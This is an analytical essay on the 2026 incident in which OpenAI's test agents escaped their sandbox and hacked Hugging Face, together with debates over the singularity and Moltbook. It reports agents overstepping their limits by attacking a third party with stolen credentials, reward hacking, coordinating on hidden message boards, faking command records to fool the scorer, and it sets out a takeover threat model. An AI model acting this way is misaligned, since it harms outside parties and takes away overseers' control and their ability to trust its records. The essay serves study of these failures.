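# Warning, Hype or Marketing: How Dramatic AI Incidents Are Read and Judged

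## How the Hugging Face break-in became public, and what was in dispute

In July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts more than a million AI models and datasets. By OpenAI's account, no human directed the attack, and the company took about a week to discover that its own software had carried it out. The facts came out gradually over the next six weeks, and many people made up their minds long before they were all known. Some saw the break-in as a turning point in the history of computing, some as a warning of worse to come, and many as an advertisement for OpenAI.

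Arguments like this one tend to follow when a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, reports something alarming. A disclosure is the first public account of an incident, a finding or a capability, and it usually comes from a party with a stake in how people interpret it. Hype means claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or broke limits that people had set for it. The break-in did both. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of such events, classes it as an incident because the malfunction and unauthorised use of an AI system directly caused the hack.

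### The test and the escape

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an AI agent when it is connected to software tools that let it run commands, read the results and go on to a next step, and it can then work towards a goal for hours or days. Developers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, usually with automatic scoring, to measure what agents can do. The benchmark in this case was ExploitGym, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and three other institutions had published in May. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that it contains 898 tasks drawn from real vulnerabilities in well-known software. In each task, the agent receives a reported flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. The agent must retrieve a piece of data called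 a flag to prove that it succeeded.

OpenAI (2026) ran ExploitGym on models that were less likely to refuse, and without the filters that block dangerous cyber activity in its products. A company might remove these safeguards to learn the most its models could do in a hacker's hands. The main remaining barrier was the sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no open connection to the internet. The agents could still reach a server inside OpenAI from which they installed software packages.

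Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public that month, had a smaller role. Agents found flaws in the package server and reached the open internet through it on 8 July, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. They first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's machines on 11 July. By 13 July they had run code on dozens of its servers, copied four private code repositories and collected credentials for several internal systems. The public knew nothing of this at the time, and OpenAI did not know that its agents were inside Hugging Face.

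### What came out, and when

The first disclosure was Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July. The company wrote that an intruder had entered part of its production systems over a weekend and reached some internal datasets and credentials, and that the attack was "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". It had logged more than 17,000 events, found no tampering with the models it hosts for the public, and reported the attack to law enforcement. It did not know whose model was behind the attack, and suggested either a commercial model that someone had tricked out of its safeguards or a freely downloadable one without any. Both suggestions were wrong, because the attack came from a developer's test of its own model.

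Outsiders that day had only Hugging Face's account, which was based on the company's own logs, analysed largely with AI. There was good reason to believe the break-in had happened, since Hugging Face had little to gain from inventing a theft of its own credentials and reporting it to the police. Readers could not tell whether a criminal was steering the agents or what the agents were after. Four days later, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still named no culprit, but it reported that earlier attackers had used AI for single jobs such as writing phishing emails, whereas this time an agent system had run the whole intrusion.

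Hugging Face also had an interest in how the incident was described, because it is a leading promoter of open models. Commercial models had refused to help it analyse the attack, so it used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. In the first account of the incident, it advised other defenders to keep such a model ready. That advice suited the company, though this does not make it wrong.

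On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible for the break-in. It said they had been looking for the solutions to ExploitGym, "going to extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal", and called the result "an unprecedented cyber incident". Reuters' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* (2026) introduced the phrase "went rogue", which OpenAI had not used in its statement. OpenAI and Hugging Face now agreed on the main facts. Outsiders knew that OpenAI had lowered the safeguards, but not how many agents had taken part, whether OpenAI had missed earlier signs, or when it had found out.

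The statement could easily mislead on that last point. OpenAI wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This was true, and OpenAI also credited Hugging Face with already having stopped the attack. But it gave no dates, and it had discovered the activity three days after Hugging Face's public notice. It also described one of the models as "pre-release", which sounded like the next product. A week later it explained that the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release.

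People still judged the incident on this basis. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the law professor Klonick (2026) noted that two members of Congress presented an AI Kill Switch Act the day after the statement. The bill would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and to be able to shut their systems down. Willison found the word "marketing" 81 times in the thread about the incident on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. By 24 July, pressure on OpenAI to say more was growing inside the industry, according to *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026).

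Reporters supplied some of the missing dates. For *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026), published around 25 July, Reuters spoke to unnamed people familiar with the investigation and to Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. They said OpenAI had noticed the hacking spree only after Hugging Face had contained it and called the FBI. The sources also described notes, apparently left by an agent for later versions of itself, on how to get free of OpenAI's constraints. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not answer when Reuters asked what they were.

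A reader in late July therefore had to weigh anonymous sources against a denial that gave no details to check. The sources were right on the main point. OpenAI's August report dates the alert that set off its investigation to 19 July and the link to Hugging Face to 20 July. Reuters was slightly wrong on a smaller point. It reported that the two companies first made contact around 20 July, but OpenAI had approached Hugging Face on 17 July, as an ordinary customer asking whether the breach had affected its own data.

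More detail followed on 27 and 28 July, when Hugging Face published a 23-page reconstruction and OpenAI added seven bullet points to its statement. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reported that most of the roughly 17,600 recorded actions had failed. News that the agents had also hacked a second company, the cloud provider Modal Labs, almost immediately proved overstated. The agents had used a program that a Modal customer had left open to the internet as a base, but Modal's own platform was intact. Forlini also suggested that the models might not have considered their work to be cheating, which was a reasonable guess from the evidence available on 29 July, but evidence from August contradicted it.

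On 5 August, two OpenAI employees, Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton, revealed at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas, that the agents had coordinated through an improvised message board and that a similar incident had occurred inside OpenAI days before the attack on Hugging Face (SC Media, 2026). According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the company had investigated the earlier incident, patched the flaw and believed the problem was fixed.

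The Black Hat talk changed what people were arguing about. For two weeks they had debated what "the agent" did, with no way of knowing that there were hundreds. noze's *OpenAI and Hugging Face at Black Hat 2026* points out that OpenAI's July statement never mentions a message board and that Hugging Face's timeline describes a single agent in a single run. The talk also explained how OpenAI had learned of its own role in the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights the moment when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

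The fullest accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a longer one with the safety group Redwood Research. METR and Redwood worked from material that OpenAI supplied and within a scope that OpenAI set. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

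The investigators also corrected the standard account of the motive. Since 21 July, OpenAI and others had said that the agents broke in to steal the answers. But the agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of finding one another. Their transcripts show that they assumed the automatic scorer would also check how they had got a flag and would fail them for cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day, does not fully agree and still calls the search for solutions online a primary driver.

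The August report moved the start of the story back two months, to 12 May, when an agent left the first note for other agents. Late that month, a team inside OpenAI saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the people on call advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, "some early signals" could have led to a faster response. Forlini (2026) observed in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still had not published the prompt, the instructions its researchers had given the agents.

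### Four claims in one story

People who say they believe or disbelieve the Hugging Face story are usually taking a position on several claims at once. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* separates what the models did, what the surrounding system permitted and what Hugging Face confirmed. A slightly different division is more useful for judging the wider argument, which combines four claims: that the event happened, that the models' own choices caused it rather than the decisions of the people running them, that the ability they showed was new, and that it is a sign of worse to come. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the next.

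Records from two companies with no reason to cover for each other show that the break-in happened, so readers can accept the claim without trusting OpenAI's motives. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after its own investigation, and it had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its logs. On 22 July, before most of this was public, Willison argued that anyone who thinks OpenAI staged the affair must also believe that Hugging Face was part of the conspiracy.

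It is harder to establish whose choices caused the break-in, because a log of the attack records what the agents did but not what would have happened under other settings. Experts disagreed about this within two days. In NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, the social scientist Hannes Cools objected that switching off safeguards "is a human decision" and that the system had followed its prompt. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, told Scientific American much the same: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." But Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, told NPR that the agent had done the hack "all by itself, as far as we can tell", and he found its decision to go after Hugging Face especially surprising.

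The agents' written reasoning, their exact instructions and the test settings could all help settle this dispute, though the best evidence would be a repeat of the test with one thing changed. Some of this evidence is now public. In one excerpt that OpenAI released, an agent notes that it is attacking a third party with a leaked credential and that this is "arguably unauthorized", then puts the goal first. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the agents were only doing as they were told. Yet people had set tasks that may have had no solution, removed the safeguards, and restarted the tests on 7 July after a compromise whose significance they had not understood. OpenAI maintains that the guardrails on its products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. The prompt, on which Cools rested part of his case, remains unpublished. On what is known, the agents picked the target and people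 created the conditions, so a complete account has to include both.

ExploitGym had reported in May that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 of its 898 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120, so it was known two months before the break-in that AI models could turn a known flaw into an attack. There was no public precedent for agents finding unknown flaws and using them against a real company with no human directing them. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls the break-in "the first publicly known case". The qualifier "publicly" matters because OpenAI's agents had already used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials on 13 May and again on 26 May. OpenAI found no connection between the later episode and the July attack, but outsiders could not have taken either episode into account when they read the word "unprecedented" in July.

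Parts of the route took little skill, because some of the credentials were publicly available on the internet and the program on Modal required no password. Other parts relied on previously unreported flaws. Outside researchers can't test the main model because OpenAI hasn't given them access to it. The claim that something new happened seems sound to me if it is limited to autonomous agents and a live target, but weaker if it is about a general leap in ability.

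The details of the July break-in cannot by themselves show whether it foretells something worse. That forecast also requires a trend across many models, knowledge of how common OpenAI's conditions are elsewhere, and some test of whether the repairs hold. In its first statement, OpenAI cited some evidence of such a trend from evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which newer models were increasingly able to sustain long, multi-step cyber operations. By August, OpenAI was calling the incident a "warning shot" and predicting that many other models, some of them open, would soon be as capable. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, went further in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writing that it "might be the last one we get". A sceptic could accept every fact in both August reports and still argue that a better sandbox would have solved the problem.

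### Four readings

Klonick counted three narratives in the first week, from people in awe of the technology, people afraid of it, and people unimpressed by OpenAI's engineering. The "marketing stunt" reaction on social media was a fourth reading. Klonick also criticized how the company had told the story.

- **A historic threshold.** The break-in shows that AI has entered a new era, a mood that Klonick illustrates with Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, who found it "quite mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously!"
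- **A warning.** A limited accident has revealed how a much worse one could come about, which is why Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI responded by renewing calls for an international ban on developing superintelligent AI.
- **Marketing.** Talk of dangerous models advertises powerful models, so the alarm serves the company that raises it.
- **An ordinary failure.** A company switched off its safeguards and built a poor enclosure, or, in the words of the security specialist Dan Guido, it was "a containment failure with the safeties turned off".

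People often confuse the claim that OpenAI staged the breach as marketing with the claim that it described a real breach in a way that promoted its models. One Bluesky user told Casey Newton, who writes the Platformer column, that the story was "basically a marketing pitch for their models". Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, called this ridiculous because OpenAI had lost control of its models, they had hacked a partner, and the police were involved. Klonick agrees that OpenAI did not stage the breach. She objects that it described its own control failure in a tone of awe, so that "the apology doubles as an advertisement". She ties this to what the historian Lee Vinsel calls criti-hype, criticism that takes an industry's grandest claims at face value. The two companies' matching records rule out a staged breach, but they don't answer Klonick's objection, because she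 accepts the basic facts of the disclosure and objects to its wording.

The readings also depend on different claims. Those who see a threshold are right only if the ability was new. Those who see a warning need the forecast to prove correct, even if the July attack took only moderate skill. The decisive evidence for Guido's reading is what people at OpenAI chose to do before and during the test. Klonick comes close to holding two of these views at once, since she thinks that OpenAI's account made its models look better than they were and that the remedy is to regulate how companies contain and test them.

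## The view that AI has crossed a historic threshold

Within days of the Hugging Face break-in, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and is now a fierce rival of Altman, both announced that the world had entered the singularity. Their reaction was stronger than Clément Delangue's amazement at the break-in. Broadly, the singularity is the point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and change becomes unpredictable. The idea has had several versions over sixty years, and whether Altman and Musk are right depends a good deal on which one they mean.

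### Sixty years of definitions

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good imagined an ultraintelligent machine, which could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good thought people would probably build the first ultraintelligent machine before 2000. He wrote that it would be the last invention humanity needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

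The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge called this threshold the "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, events will move so fast that people will have to discard their existing models of the world. He noted that John von Neumann had used the word in the 1950s, apparently for ordinary technical progress, but Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. He expected an abrupt change that might surprise even the researchers who caused it, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

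The futurist Ray Kurzweil popularised the term "singularity" with a 2005 book. According to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he predicted that AI would reach human-level intelligence around 2029 and that people and computers would essentially merge around 2045. On that timeline, human-level AI comes before the singularity, which is still about nineteen years away.

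Altman offered a much gentler version in June 2025, in an essay called "The Gentle Singularity". It begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" (quoted by thezvi in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*). An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns. According to McKay, in *Sam Altman says the Singularity is Here, and it's Disappointingly Boring*, Altman meant that AI is becoming smarter than people in many ways while most people's lives go on much as before. Altman described AI's help with AI research as a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", the process of AI repeatedly building better AI. Some readers took him to be claiming more. Kahn (2025), for example, explained the event horizon in *Past the event horizon?* as the point at which AI begins to improve itself.

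The event Vinge described would be impossible to miss. Altman's version is compatible with daily life continuing as normal, which makes it easier to believe and much harder to test.

### What Altman and Musk said in July 2026

Altman said "We are now, like, in the singularity" on the podcast Relentless, released on 25 July, four days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. He said that he and his colleagues used to discuss such a moment over lunch "in a very not-serious way", and that he expected it to be "awesome for the world". He also called some other companies' visions "quite terrifying". Zahn's ABC News report, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), opens by stating that Altman claims AI can now improve itself. In the remarks Zahn quotes, Altman neither says this nor mentions the break-in. The timing made it natural for reporters to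 connect his remarks with the break-in.

Musk linked the Hugging Face incident to a historic threshold when he wrote "We are in the Singularity" on X, in reply to a post about recent advances that included it. But Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) notes that he had been arguing this since January, so the break-in cannot have persuaded him. His record on dates is also poor. Electrek (2026) reports that in 2024 he predicted artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across all kinds of intellectual work, by 2025, then moved the date to 2026 when 2025 ended.

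Other prominent people did not go as far. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had spoken in May of the "foothills of the singularity", and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dismissed such talk as "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* The scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives making the claim had defined what they meant. His complaint seems fair about the claims made in July, though Altman had sketched a meaning in an essay the year before.

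### The case that the threshold is real

AI now does much of the work of making AI, and a good case for the threshold can start from that fact without mentioning the break-in. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the fullest public figures, which run to May 2026. By then Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its main codebase, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

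Anthropic also asks each new Claude model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 the best Claude model made the program run about three times as fast, and by April 2026 its successor made it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. The size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the original program was, so the result does not mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster. The comparison with the human still holds because both worked on the same task.

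Progress outside the company has also been quick. In March 2024, the best Claude model could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, succeeding half the time. Two years later, the figure was twelve hours. Anthropic estimates that this length now doubles roughly every four months, down from every seven. AI has also solved famous problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that very able people had failed to solve for decades. Machines have therefore already surpassed humans in some of the intellectual activities on Good's list.

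Someone who accepts all this can add that people would not notice crossing a gradual threshold. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week, compares it to falling into a large black hole. The traveller crosses the event horizon and is cut off from the rest of the universe for ever, yet "everything still seems the same as before". If the singularity is like that, people will be able to date it only in hindsight, and the lack of a dramatic break in 2026 is no evidence against it.

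That is a fair reply to anyone who expects a sudden, obvious change, but it isn't evidence for the claim, because life would also seem the same if no horizon existed. Quiroz-Gutierrez observes that, on Altman's view, each new ability could be taken as another sign that the transformation has arrived. Bostrom himself sees only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement. He says current models don't keep learning from their work, so using one is like having a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

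### Did the agents want anything, and could OpenAI stop them?

Brian Jackson, a research director at the advisory firm Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that escaping the sandbox was only part of what a singularity would involve. The AI would also have to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself, "and that didn't happen at all". The agents were trying to finish a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

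Jackson said this in July, and later evidence complicates the claim but does not overturn it. The agents did form goals of their own, such as finding out how the scorer worked, but these served the test that OpenAI had set. OpenAI took about a week to learn what the agents were doing, and could then switch them off. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that they could have kept running without OpenAI's computers.

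So Jackson is right about the break-in, but his test is less useful for the larger question, because a machine could set off an intelligence explosion without wanting anything for itself. Good's ultraintelligent machine might be perfectly docile. The explosion would still go ahead if a company told an obedient AI to design a better AI, and told each new one to do the same.

The escape does little to support Vinge's view that confining a superhuman intelligence is impractical. He described a mind that thinks perhaps a million times faster than the people confining it and talks them into letting it out. OpenAI's agents found holes in a package server, which takes skill but is far from what he described.

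### Do models improve themselves?

In the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, who work on technology and business there, argue that today's systems have neither of the features that define a singularity. The first is self-improvement. A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts and which then stay fixed, so the model that broke into Hugging Face "learned nothing from what it did". A smarter model requires a new training run, which people start. Riemer and Peter grant that models help with parts of the process, for example by generating training data or writing the software around the model, but they say people always start it.

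The point about weights is correct but matters less than it seems to, because Good's machine does not rewrite itself either; it designs another machine. A model with frozen weights could in principle do all the work of building its successor. The important question is how much of that work people still do, and on that question the objection has become weaker during 2026. Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% over 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000.

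However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. Anthropic finds the largest remaining gap in choosing what to work on. It took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone off on an unhelpful detour and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The 64% is therefore better evidence that mistakes are easy to improve on than that Claude has better judgement than the staff.

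Riemer and Peter are right that improving AI still depends on people. Even Anthropic, which has a commercial reason to overstate Claude's abilities, says of recursive self-improvement, "We are not there yet". But Riemer and Peter are wrong to treat that dependence as a fixed fact about the technology, because the human share of the work has been shrinking every quarter.

They also argue that "surpass" makes no sense here, since there is "no single ladder" for humans and machines to climb. AI far exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that a child can do. This is a good reason to distrust any single figure for machine intelligence, but it doesn't refute Good's definition, which needs no common scale because it requires a machine to outperform people at every intellectual activity. Musk said in July that AI is "already superhuman at many things", which is a weaker claim than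 Good's definition requires.

Even a closed loop might not produce runaway growth. Suppose each generation of AI improved the next, but by half as much as the time before: a gain of 10 points, then 5, then 2.5. The total gain would never exceed 20 points, however long the process continued. An explosion requires gains that stay the same size or grow. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that philosophers who defend the hypothesis have not adequately supported their assumptions about growth. Human review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude writes code faster than people can check it.

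### Moltbook

Six months before the break-in, a website called Moltbook caused the same excitement on much weaker grounds. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026 as a discussion forum where only AI agents were supposed to post while humans watched. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model act as a personal assistant. More than 150,000 agents registered within three days. They debated whether they were conscious, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and wrote manifestos about the end of the human age.

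Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla, wrote that it was "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently, as quoted in the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. Karpathy also shared screenshots of a post in which an agent asked for private spaces where humans could not watch. According to Business Today (2026), MIT Technology Review later found that a human posing as a bot had written the post.

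People could easily pose as bots on Moltbook. The security firm Wiz discovered that the site had left its database open and that about 17,000 people were behind its advertised 1.5 million agents. Even the real bots needed a person to set them up and tell them how to behave, which is why MIT Technology Review, quoted in Schneier's *On Moltbook* (2026), called the site "more puppetry than autonomy".

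Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure how much people were directing the agents on Moltbook. OpenClaw agents run on a schedule, every few hours, so an agent that nobody interferes with should post at regular intervals. Li took the gaps between each account's posts and divided their standard deviation by their average. An account that posts every four hours scores close to zero, and one that posts three times in ten minutes and then not for two days scores above 1. Of the 9,838 accounts with enough posts to judge, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked as if people were prompting them, and the rest fell in between. Li also traced six viral themes to their first posters and found that none had clearly begun with an autonomous agent.

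Irregular timing is indirect evidence, since a faulty server could also produce it. Li's best check came by accident, when Moltbook went offline for 44 hours and reset every agent's login, so the owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first six hours after it came back, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This suggests that the irregular accounts had attentive owners, but it doesn't prove that the owners wrote the posts. Li also found no link between an account's timing and the promotional or task-like wording of its posts. The percentages are best treated as rough estimates. The finding about the viral posts is firmer, because journalists reached much the same conclusion by other means.

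Li points out that tens of thousands of agents on Moltbook were reading and answering one another, on a scale no earlier experiment had approached. Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 therefore went too far in concluding that "Everything about Moltbook is hype". But *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) found that only 4.1% of interactions were reciprocal. The agents that talked most about consciousness interacted least. The paper also described the agents' religion and systems of government as spontaneous, which fits poorly with Li's results.

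### From one event to an era

Musk used the same word for Moltbook in January and for the Hugging Face break-in in July, although people were involved in most of the famous Moltbook posts and nobody directed the Hugging Face attack. He also used it in November for a claimed safety improvement in driving software, if a forum post by srmanuel (2026), *Welcome to the Singularity*, quotes him correctly.

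A striking event is good evidence for a new era only if it would have been much less likely without one. The break-in does not meet that standard. OpenAI's agents were persistent and good at exploiting software flaws, and the barrier around them had such flaws, so they could have got out whether or not AI was close to designing its own successors. The attack was autonomous, and we can learn from it about the agents' skill at hacking and the state of OpenAI's defences, but very little about how fast AI research is speeding up.

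Evidence for the larger claim would have to come from that research. One sign would be AI systems that choose their own research questions, choose better than good researchers do on good days, and get results that hold up in full-sized models. Another would be capabilities that improve faster with each generation while the number of chips and staff stays the same. Those numbers would have to stay the same because a company can also speed up progress by spending more. People outside the company would need to be able to check both signs.

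Vinge also said that if he was wrong, computer hardware would become very powerful and then level off, because nobody had managed to automate the complicated work of designing it. The equivalent today would be if the length of the tasks that AI can complete leveled off, even as AI took over nearly all the coding and experiments at the companies that build it. Anthropic had not yet seen this happen in its figures up to May 2026.

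## The view that such incidents are warnings to act on

People can see the Hugging Face break-in as a warning without believing that July was a turning point in history. In debates about AI, a warning shot is a limited incident that people take as evidence that a much worse one is possible. OpenAI was using the term for its own break-in by August. On 3 September, the sponsors of several state laws on frontier AI said in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) that the summer's incidents should serve as "a warning shot to us all".

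People who see such incidents as warnings argue that researchers had predicted for years that an AI trained to score well would find ways to do so that its makers never intended, which is called reward hacking. Most known cases had been small cheats inside a test, but in July the cheating spread to another company's servers. On this view, AI's abilities are still growing and the next system to fail in this way will probably be able to do more, so it is only weak comfort that Hugging Face suffered so little damage.

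Even people sceptical of grand claims about AI accept much of this. Marcus, in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, was somewhat reassured that the system was "just trying to cheat on a test" and had not developed a motive of its own. He still expected more incidents of the same type, because every guardrail built so far has had holes.

*Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Because this happened at both companies, it is harder to blame on one badly built sandbox. But both companies were testing how well their models could hack, so the incidents are weaker evidence about agents doing ordinary office work.

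People can also draw the wrong lesson from a real warning. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, objected in July to people who said the incident proved that current alignment techniques don't work. Alignment means getting an AI to pursue what people actually want. Shlegeris suspected that OpenAI had given some of the models no alignment training, in which case their behaviour could not show that such training fails. He worried that people concerned about AI risk would overclaim and then "look foolish when more evidence comes out".

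The August evidence changed the mind of the economist Joshua Gans, who had long argued that society should wait for signs of real harm before slowing AI down, since slowing it has costs too. After reading the METR and Redwood report, Gans (2026) wrote in *It's worse* that the time to act had come much sooner than he had imagined, though he admitted that there were no good options. His change of mind carries some weight because he had said beforehand that evidence would move him.

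### What surprised one of the investigators

Few outsiders have seen as much of the evidence as Ajeya Cotra, one of the three people who carried out that investigation. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), she, Ryan Greenblatt and Hjalmar Wijk spent six unpaid days at OpenAI's offices analysing roughly 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI had the right to redact their report, but the three said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

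In her post about the attack, Cotra listed five things she had got wrong before she started. Three of them concerned how many agents there were, how much they communicated and what their goals were, and the August report corrected the public account on all three. For example, she had thought that reports of agents "leaving notes" for one another might be garbled, but she found several message boards and at least two channels on the open internet.

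Her other two surprises matter more for how bad a later case could be. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group learn how the scorer worked, and agents often pressed one another to make these "sacrifices". Agents also tried to falsify the record of their actions. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent pretended to run one command while running another in the background. These were small, fairly obvious attempts to fool the automatic scorer, but a human investigator would be reading the same logs. Cotra saw no agent succeed in rewriting its logs afterwards, though her material covered only 7 to 13 July.

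She compared the July attack with the reward hacks publicly known six months earlier, which typically involved a single agent that edited a test or looked up an answer. Measured from there, she wrote, the attack seemed to her "more than 50% of the way" to AI taking over completely. She was judging how far agents had moved in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, not the probability of a takeover. She argued that another jump of that size could lead agents to try to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and she expected them to be capable of it within about six months, or by early 2027. To take over, the hidden agents would still have to draw in newer models and weaken the systems that monitor them, while the company and eventually governments came to depend on AI for more of their work.

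Cotra's observations are much stronger than her forecast, which extrapolates from two data points and rests partly on how the incident felt to her. The agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in the transcripts she describes shows them seeking lasting control of a company. She concedes that they were not trying very hard to be sneaky. In her view, this made the warning so clear, and later agents might hide their tracks from people as carefully as these tried to hide them from the scorer. If so, a year without known incidents would not be reassuring by itself, which makes her forecast hard to disprove unless investigators can look inside the companies again.

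### Does a mild first case mean a mild danger?

The economist and blogger Tyler Cowen drew the opposite lesson from the limited damage. Scott Alexander disagreed with him in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. By Alexander's account, Cowen reasoned that an AI had now hacked a company and the result was not so bad, so people should worry less about how bad such attacks will be.

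Alexander answered with three analogies. In the first, a doctor finds early-stage cancer in a patient whose only symptom is a mild cough. In the second, forecasters warn of a hurricane, and the first cloud to reach the town brings light rain. In both cases the first sign confirms that the danger is real, and its mildness is no reason to relax because the danger grows. In the third, the first bomb to fall on Pearl Harbor hits an empty part of a ship. Here the danger does not have to grow, because many more bombs are coming and some will hit people.

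The correct inference depends on whether later incidents will resemble the first. If they will, each one has about the same chance of being serious. Someone might initially think it equally likely that 90% of such incidents are mild and that only 50% are. One mild incident should raise their confidence in the 90% figure from 50% to about 64%. Under these conditions Cowen is right, although one case does not change the estimate very much.

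If more capable systems can cause more harmful incidents, the first incidents will be mild because the first systems are the weakest. This is true whether the danger later levels off or keeps growing, so a mild first incident gives no reason to favour either possibility. This is the situation in the cancer and hurricane analogies.

The Pearl Harbor analogy holds even if incidents don't become more dangerous over time. If each incident had an independent 1% chance of being a disaster, the first would almost certainly be mild, but the chance of at least one disaster in 200 incidents would be about 87%.

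Alexander's analogies assume that we know how a danger from AI agents will develop. Doctors know how an untreated tumour behaves because they have followed many of them, but nobody has watched a danger from AI agents run its course. Alexander relies instead on the known damage hackers can do and on AI's steady improvement since 2017. That is good evidence that abilities will rise, but harm also depends on defences and on what the agents are trying to do. Companies can close the security holes that agents used last time, but Hugging Face's defences don't explain why the damage was so limited. As Alexander pointed out, the agents got in and then went back to their exam, and agents with a different aim might have stayed.

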